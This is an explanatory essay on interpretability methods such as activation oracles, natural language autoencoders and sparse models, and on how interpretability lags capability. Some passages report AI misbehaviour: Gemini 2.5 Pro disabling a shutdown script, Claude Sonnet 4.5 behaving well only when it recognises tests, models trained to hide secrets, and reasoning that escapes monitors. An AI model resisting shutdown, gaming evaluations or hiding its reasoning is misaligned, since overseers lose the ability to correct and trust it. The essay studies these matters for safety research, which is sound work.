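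The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quote, changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its single-quote value, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

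They call these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand. A successful edit shows that the dense model contains matching information, but not that it processes that information through the same circuit. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it may leave out part of the dense model's activations, as other autoencoders do.

### Would a developer accept the cost?

Developers are unlikely to pay 100 times as much for their main product. Gao and colleagues instead propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. That would be cheaper, but it would cover only the text chosen for training, a serious gap if the aim is to find unexpected behaviour.

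They also propose building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, as a guide to what to look for in larger ones. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If the same multiplier of 100 to 1,000 applied, a sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is more than common estimates for GPT-4. A large company could afford that once, but it would first have to find a way to keep such a model readable.

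A reference model is useful only if larger models reuse its circuits. Some small-scale evidence suggests that they do. The long-list trick also worked on dense models, and sparse and dense models mostly do badly at predicting the same tokens, though this could also be true of two quite different programs. However, a small model can't contain a circuit for something it can't do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, commented on Gao's announcement of the work to ask how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

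## Can an AI system write the description?

People can't label a large model's parts one at a time. In November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website where researchers share data about the insides of models, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. At five minutes each, labeling all the neurons would take one person about 360 working years.

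Language models can write descriptions at this scale, and many of them are useful. Finding out which descriptions are true is much harder, because a language model can write just as fluently about something it has misread.

### Propose, predict and score

Most automated labelling follows a loop that researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023:

1. Show a language model some texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
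2. Give a language model only the description and ask it to predict the neuron's activations on other texts.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by calculating their correlation.

Here is how two descriptions of an imaginary neuron might do:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "Colorado and places in it" | Predicted from "western US states" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 9 | 10 | 10 |
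| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utah | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| snow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denver | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first description scores 0.99 and the second scores 0.35, but the second would score 0.85 if the sample did not include "Utah". The loop's reliability therefore depends on the texts in the sample. A good score also doesn't show that the network learned anything, since Heap and colleagues got good scores from networks with random weights.

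This loop describes one part of a network at a time. Several newer tools instead describe everything in the residual stream at a particular token.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's layers, the software takes an activation v from the original model, rescales it, and adds it to the placeholder's residual stream h:

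h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the software stretches it to (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9).

Training rewards the oracle for giving known answers. In some of the million or so examples, it answers questions about an assistant's hidden instructions. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training took only 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

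The main tests used models with secrets. In one set, called Taboo, each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but has been trained never to write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow secret instructions written in base64, it scored 59% against 52%. These results are impressive because the oracle was not trained on any activations from fine-tuned models. But it was still wrong on Taboo nearly four times in five, and it had not been trained to express doubt.

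Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people and gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for the open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% without oracle training. The fine-tuned models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about those facts. Asking them directly therefore worked much better, though an oracle is more useful when a model won't answer.

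### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody has a full list of what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the squared error:

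‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. In some early runs, they became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text before each token, and later penalized it for moving too far from its starting point. Reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60% to 80% by the end.

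The two copies could still have developed a code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether descriptions correspond to something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from both the original and the edited description. When they added the difference between these reconstructions to the model's own activation, it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about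 half the time.

That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a more convincing experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made an odd answer much more likely, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the setting was fragile, and the behaviour did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

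Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing exercise in which AI auditors found a model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the paper's tool and in under 3% without it.

### Words that a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words rather than sentences, and no language model writes the list. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. With U for the unembedding, the word list for an activation h comes from

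lens(h) = softmax(U × rescale(J × h))

Suppose that raising one entry of the stream by 0.1 raises the final score of "rabbit" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The average effect is 2 per unit, so an activation with 1.5 in that entry adds 3 to the score of "rabbit", ignoring rescaling. Averaging over many texts finds words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, even if the model doesn't output them in this text.

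When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few such word directions. They compare it to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience that a small amount of information is available to many brain processes at once. They found that suppressing the J-space left the model fluent but made it worse at complex reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

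These variables are attractive for readable source code because they come with names and many parts of the network seem to use them. But most of the model's features are outside the J-space. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Because J is an average, it can misrepresent what an activation does in a particular text. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

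### Describing changes to the weights

A tool that reads activations can miss behaviour that the chosen text doesn't trigger, which a description of the weights could in principle cover.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They created many artificial weight changes with known effects and used them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Attaching the adapter to another fine-tuned version of the model made that version describe its own change. The descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept settings, one about hidden behaviours and one about new knowledge.

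But the models never receive the weights as a list of numbers. They run with the changed weights and answer in words, so this is closer to a trained self-report than to weight introspection. A model with a change unlike any in the training set might describe that change badly.

Researchers can also run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and describe the difference. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle did about as well as a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. Both could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most Taboo models. Further training on activation differences improved the results on held-out models.

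Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler takes another network's weights as input, but they tested it on small transformers compiled with Tracr. Ordinary language models are much harder to read this way. An 8-billion-weight model would be an enormous input, and the same network can be written in many forms, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's behaviour. A layer of only 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and a weight-reading network should give the same answer for all of them.

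### How often are the descriptions wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they were about broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims generally damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

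Anyone can check a claim about the input by reading the input. Auditors most want claims about a model's unspoken reasoning, but they can't confirm those by reading any text. We should not assume that these claims are more accurate than the ones we can check.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. If the verbalizer always writes "king" for activations about queens, the reconstructor can learn to reverse the mistake and reconstruct the activations perfectly from false descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His descriptions identified the right activation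 among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found direct evidence that the two goals can diverge. They trained autoencoders for the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. By round 500, the reconstructions were better still, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a text's author had lived.

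They then added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the original autoencoder wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The autoencoder trained with the reward and penalty throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, which is safer but much less informative. Descriptions therefore need to be judged on how informative they are as well as on their error rate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, which at least makes a false claim harder to miss among correct ones.

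Oracles also give vague answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4% of answers to 77 questions about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. In a larger test, an oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its approach to an arithmetic problem. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% were left after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone.

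### Reading or guessing?

That last step deals with text inversion, in which a describing model infers the nearby text from an activation and then answers as any reader of that text would. The answer can be correct without revealing anything about the original model's processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on one common type of test, a language model given only the text matched or beat tools with access to activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles.

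A good control keeps the words the same and changes what the model knows. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the researchers gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing information. For example, one version stated a swimming pool's length and width, and the other stated only its area. They then ran the oracle on neutral phrases that the model wrote for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same classification for both. It never identified the missing information, and it reported something missing 59% of the time when the problem was complete. The activations on those phrases may not have reflected the difference, but the false alarms would still be a serious fault.

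The describing model may also answer from its own knowledge. Qwen3 has information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests that it tends to withhold, and an oracle made from Qwen3 has it too. The oracle sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations than when they did. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the oracle's censorship.

There is some evidence that AI systems can genuinely read activations. The same oracle detected that researchers were pushing a model towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in the model's text. Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to judge writers' ages, their native languages and the periods of old books. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its activations than from the documents. The descriptions had evidently brought out information that Qwen3-8B represents but cannot readily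 report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with just the documents, so a stronger model could have found the information without access to activations.

Predicting behaviour is harder. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps people predict the effect of editing a prompt. For example, they might predict whether a model will still misstate a function's range after the function's parameters are renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers ran the edited prompts, so they knew the right answers. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the transcript.

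One response is to make text inversion visible. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. A reader can compare the reconstruction with the original text and spot invented details. This makes the answers easier to check, but the method is less suited to finding things the model represents that aren't in the text.

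### Verbal summaries and the tests for source code

A natural language autoencoder's description is easy to read, but it covers only one activation, from one layer at one token. Describing a 10,000-token transcript this way would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation. Each description also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance in its activation unexplained. Bazzani and Mossing's improved version reads 28 layers and draws on earlier tokens, but it still reconstructs only one activation.

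The reconstructor makes English descriptions partly runnable and editable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced an activation in Claude Haiku 3.5 with one reconstructed from the edited poem description, the model consistently rhymed with "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, so they had to add the difference between two reconstructions instead. A programmer would expect an edit to work every time. The parts of a description also aren't properly separable, because nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence.

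Even a perfect description of an activation would give the value of a variable at one moment, without the rule that produced it. The description of the couplet shows that "rabbit" was under consideration, but not how the model found a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses.

Language models can write descriptions in code or in English, and code is easier to test because researchers can run it against the network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights this way, using Python, but most of the nonzero weights failed.

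## How far is interpretability behind capability?

Measures of AI capability are flawed, but researchers calculate them in much the same way for successive models, so they show a trend. Interpretability results have no common unit, which makes it hard to say how far the field is behind capability.

One rough measure is the age of the models that researchers hope to understand completely. In late 2025 Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's sparse-transformer paper, wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that good metrics, and work to improve on them, could get the field to an interpretable GPT-1. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. By this measure interpretability is about eight years behind capability, and the gap will grow by a year each year until somebody succeeds.

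### How people measure capability

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled engineers to do computing tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

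P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant k sets how quickly P falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

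The estimates are imprecise even below that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, both taken from METR's data file. Those two points imply a k of about 0.6, which predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks and 56% of eight-hour tasks. Because the curve is flat, small errors in the success rates change the horizon a lot. If the true rates were five percentage points lower, the 50% horizon would be under nine hours. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

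The chosen success rate also matters. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released three months apart, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. The set of tasks matters too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model had not changed.

The same multiple in time horizon can also represent different gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

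METR's main tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and software can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, which show that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than in METR's tests. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

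A second measure is the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch gives GPT-4 (March 2023) 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. The score rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year between the last two. A point has no everyday meaning, but the index scores all three models on the same scale.

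Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. So models are getting better at real work, but how much better is uncertain.

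### Six years of interpretability results

Here are some of the main interpretability results for language models since 2020:

| Year | Model | Unit read | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16-layer Wikipedia model | Neurons | All 160 sampled had a pattern | A student saw something in common in at least 3 of the top 25 texts |
| 2022 | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | One behaviour traced to over two dozen heads | Switching off the other heads |
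| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | 1.7% interpretable | A description predicts the activations |
| 2023 | One-layer model, 512 neurons | Autoencoder features | Median score of 12, against 0 for neurons | One researcher's blind scoring |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million autoencoder features | As good as a model with 10% of the training compute | Reconstructions replace activations |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Graphs of single prompts | Satisfying for about 25% of prompts | The researchers' impression |
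| 2026 | OpenAI's sparse Python model | Single nonzero weights | 15% passed | A short program predicts where the weight matters |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job | Judgement in a preliminary audit |
| 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Single neurons | 73% of the avoidable damage undone | Predictions from a description replace strong activations |
| 2026 | Claude models, including Opus 4.6 | Whole activations | 60–80% of variance explained | An activation rebuilt from an English description |

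The unit and the test change in nearly every row, so the percentages alone give the misleading impression that readability collapsed after 2020 and then recovered. A low percentage on a strict test, such as the 15% for single weights, can be a better result than a high percentage on a loose one.

The GPT-4 figure appears in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other organisations. The survey divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. All three have unsolved problems, but the difficulty of checking descriptions explains why the field has no standard measure of progress. METR can score an agent because people know what a finished task looks like. But hardly anyone knows the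 right description of a trained network, except for tiny ones such as those that do modular addition, so researchers can't score a method by comparing its output with a known answer.

### What has moved and what has not

The size of the largest model studied is the easiest measure of interpretability progress, and it has grown about as fast as capability. The Wikipedia model had about 134 million weights in its MLP layers, and Cammarata now reports results for models with trillions of weights. That is at least a 7,000-fold increase in six years, or a doubling every five or six months.

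But size is a poor measure, because anyone who can run a large model can record its neurons. A stricter count would include only networks that researchers have described almost completely, and no general language model qualifies yet. The modular addition network of 2023 had 227,000 weights, and the largest ordinary transformer that Huang and colleagues turned into a program in 2026 had about three million in its layers. That is a 13-fold rise in three years, but each of these networks does one simple task.

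Researchers could instead measure how much of a model's behaviour their description accounts for. The GPT-4 result suggests doing this by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss as the description. A small rise in loss can correspond to a great deal of training. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training, which is close to what OpenAI researchers measured for early language models. Cutting C to a tenth then raises the loss by only 12%. A description with that error might seem nearly complete, but it would lack whatever the other nine-tenths of the training had added. By the same rough formula, the 2.9% rise in loss that Goodfire's team reported after switching off most neurons would correspond to losing 44% of the training compute.

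Models generally learn common patterns early and rarer ones later, so a description worth 10% of the compute could cover grammar and well-known facts while missing the abilities that distinguish the model from its predecessor.

This measure hasn't clearly improved. Braun and colleagues' 2026 decomposition of a small language model performed about as well as a model given 8% to 12% of the original's training, close to the GPT-4 result of two years earlier. Their task was harder in that they decomposed all the layers at once, while the GPT-4 autoencoder replaced activations at a single point, but easier in that their model was far smaller.

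For a developer, the most important measure of interpretability is whether looking inside a model works better than not looking. Until recently there was little evidence that it did, and sparse autoencoders often performed worse than simpler methods.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a clear exception from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It was better than earlier models at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. More realistic tests might have revealed the same thing, but this method worked with the tests the team already had.

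Interpretability can also help people build models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts points out that close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. He counts that work as interpretability even when it relies on intuition and informal experiments.

There are now several advantages of this kind. But nobody has measured them on the same tasks year after year, so we can't say how fast they are growing or whether they are keeping pace with the models' capabilities.

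### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He gave the company a goal for 2027: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems."

His own forecast was slower. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which would be about three years or more before interpretability was ready. To gain time, he proposed export controls on chips. These might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and using some of that lead for interpretability would close only part of the gap.

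The 2027 goal is much more modest than readable source code. Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan, which can reveal a tumour without explaining how cells work. He said that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of them, but detecting problems might not require finding the rest.

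With 2027 about to start, the published evidence falls far short of the goal. For example, AI auditors using natural language autoencoders found a model's planted motive in at most 15% of attempts, which isn't reliable detection. Whether current tools can detect most problems is harder to judge, because nobody has a list of a large model's real problems. Researchers have to plant problems and look for those instead, and problems that arise on their own in training may be harder to find. Anthropic could also have better unpublished tools.

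### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely in response to the speed of AI progress. It now works on problems that it expects to matter for making advanced AI safe. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

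*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision mainly through the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but the researchers could not say how much a smaller error helped or how small it needed to be. They learned much more from trying the autoencoders on specific tasks, as in the harmful-prompt test, where linear probes did better.

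The team now starts with what it calls a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a real goal, and tries the simplest methods first. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and did not need to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the cause was confusion between two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

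In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws a similar lesson from the Sonnet 4.5 tests, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. He and his team think too many researchers choose problems because they find them intellectually satisfying, though they don't argue that others should stop trying to reverse-engineer networks.

Gao defends full understanding first by comparing it to debugging. A programmer who inserts print statements gets a few clues at a time, which can easily mislead, while one who uses a debugger may quickly discover several wrong assumptions. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

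As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small with circuits in OpenAI's sparse models. The GPT-2 circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and it left the MLP layers unexplained. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits are much smaller, but OpenAI trained these models to be readable, whereas GPT-2 is an ordinary model. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison harder, though he thinks the methods could probably be extended to existing models.

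A commenter on his essay argues that if developers use a detector to decide which behaviour to reward, they encourage the model to do the same thing in a form that the detector misses. Pragmatic methods might therefore become less useful the more developers rely on them. A fuller understanding should make it easier to fix the cause of a problem and harder for training to hide it. This is plausible, but no existing description is complete enough to test it on a large model.

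For the next year or two, the pragmatic team has the better case, since its methods already help with real models. Its proxy tasks also give interpretability a rough measure of progress, which it has lacked. But these tasks measure usefulness, and a tool can be useful without bringing researchers closer to a complete description of a network. The Gemini project, for example, answered an important question without making the network any more readable.

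### Could AI agents close the gap?

The main reason to expect interpretability to catch up is that very few people have worked on it, and AI agents can now do some of the work. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on it full-time. Wiblin speaks of hundreds of researchers. Developers could run far more AI agents than either number.

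Neural networks also suit automated research, because an agent can repeat an experiment on one as often as needed. Tigges and colleagues already rely on agents to experiment on neurons and describe them.

There is now some evidence that AI can greatly speed up research. METR's staff had access to internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

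The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. But the acceleration is in capability, which is the bigger problem for optimists about interpretability.

Suppose that without AI agents, interpretability needs eight more years and dangerously powerful AI needs two. If agents double the speed of both, interpretability needs four years and dangerously powerful AI needs one, so interpretability still arrives too late. It would have to speed up four times as much as capability for the two to arrive together. A large supply of agents therefore helps only if interpretability gets a larger share of them than it has of human researchers, or if agents are better at interpretability than at building models.

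AI models may be worse at the part that matters most, designing good tests of a description of a network. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test of a description needs similar judgement, and Sharkey and colleagues' survey suggests that such tests are among the field's greatest needs.

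Software can score some parts of interpretability automatically, and agents should improve quickly at those parts. But they may raise the score without improving the description, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing trained natural language autoencoders for too long.

The evidence so far better supports the claim that the gap is widening. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about 17 points, while nobody produced a complete readable description of even a small language model. Agents have made labeling neurons much cheaper, which could narrow the gap quickly if a lack of accurate labels turns out to be the main obstacle. It would be a stronger sign of narrowing if an agent invented a test of such descriptions and experts adopted it.

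### When written reasoning becomes harder to read

This gap has been tolerable partly because many models write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it without special tools, though it isn't always an accurate account of what the network computed. The Gemini project shows how much a chain of thought can reveal.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less readable. If that continues, developers will lose their easiest way of finding out why a model did something and will have to rely more on reading activations and weights.

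Models can also do more without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tests the model on tasks it must answer immediately. The 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute got a similar estimate of 30 minutes using only maths. Earlier in the year, the team had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper's estimate is rough, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra can do nearly all of the tasks.

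Some of the clearest gains were on tasks that need several steps, such as looking up one item to learn which to look up next. Astra also improved on the Sally-Anne test, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away. To answer, a model has to track a belief that it represents as false. This ability is also useful for deceiving people, and Astra can now track false beliefs without writing anything a monitor could read.

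## What speaks for and against a full source-like description?

Slow progress in interpretability could mean that a full description of a large model is hard to produce, or that no readable one exists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leans towards the second view. In a 2024 talk reported by the technology site Xataka, he said that, for fundamental reasons, he doesn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they may get some interesting clues. He was more hopeful about building AI that reaches its answers through interpretable steps.

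Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a fuller case against seeking a source-like description in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They think AI researchers should similarly study patterns of activity across many of a model's neurons, because nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of processes a person could grasp.

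The weather comparison is better as an argument about prediction than about description. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, has rules that fit in a few lines of code, but often the only way to find out what a large pattern will do is to run it. Similarly, a source-like description of a model could be complete without letting anyone foresee everything the model will do, which would make the description less useful but not impossible.

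Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. For example, the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, shared a clear pattern in one dataset but a different pattern in another. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model does one task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. These cases show that early explanations were often too simple, which is a reason to test new ones on more varied text, but they don't show that accurate explanations can't exist.

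Five other arguments are more specific:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A large model has learned a vast number of facts and patterns. No short text can hold them all. | A complete description is too long to read. | Put the facts in a searchable table and read only the algorithm. |
| No clean modules | Readable code has a separate part for each job. Some of a model's skills come from many overlapping rules. | Those skills have no readable program. | A long list of rules is still a program. |
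| Non-uniqueness | Several circuits can explain the same behaviour. The usual tests can't choose between them. | No single description is the model's source code. | The circuits may do the same computation, and stricter tests can separate those that don't. |
| Hardness | A readable description needs small circuits. Finding the smallest ones can take impossibly long. | Nobody can compute the description. | This is the worst case, and easier searches find useful circuits. |
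| Unnamed concepts | Readers have to understand a program's variables. Some of a model's concepts have no human name. | People can't understand those parts. | People can define new terms. |

### How long would the description be?

Partimus' *Qwen3-32B* gives that model 64 layers, and a configuration file on Hugging Face for a model of the Qwen3 design gives each MLP layer 25,600 neurons. That makes 3,276,800 neuron poles. With a 15-word label for each pole, the labels come to:

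3,276,800 × 15 = 49,152,000 words

One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year could read all 3.3 million labels in about 20 months. At one label per line, the list would be less than a tenth as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has about 40 million lines. The labels alone are therefore well within the range of what teams of programmers manage.

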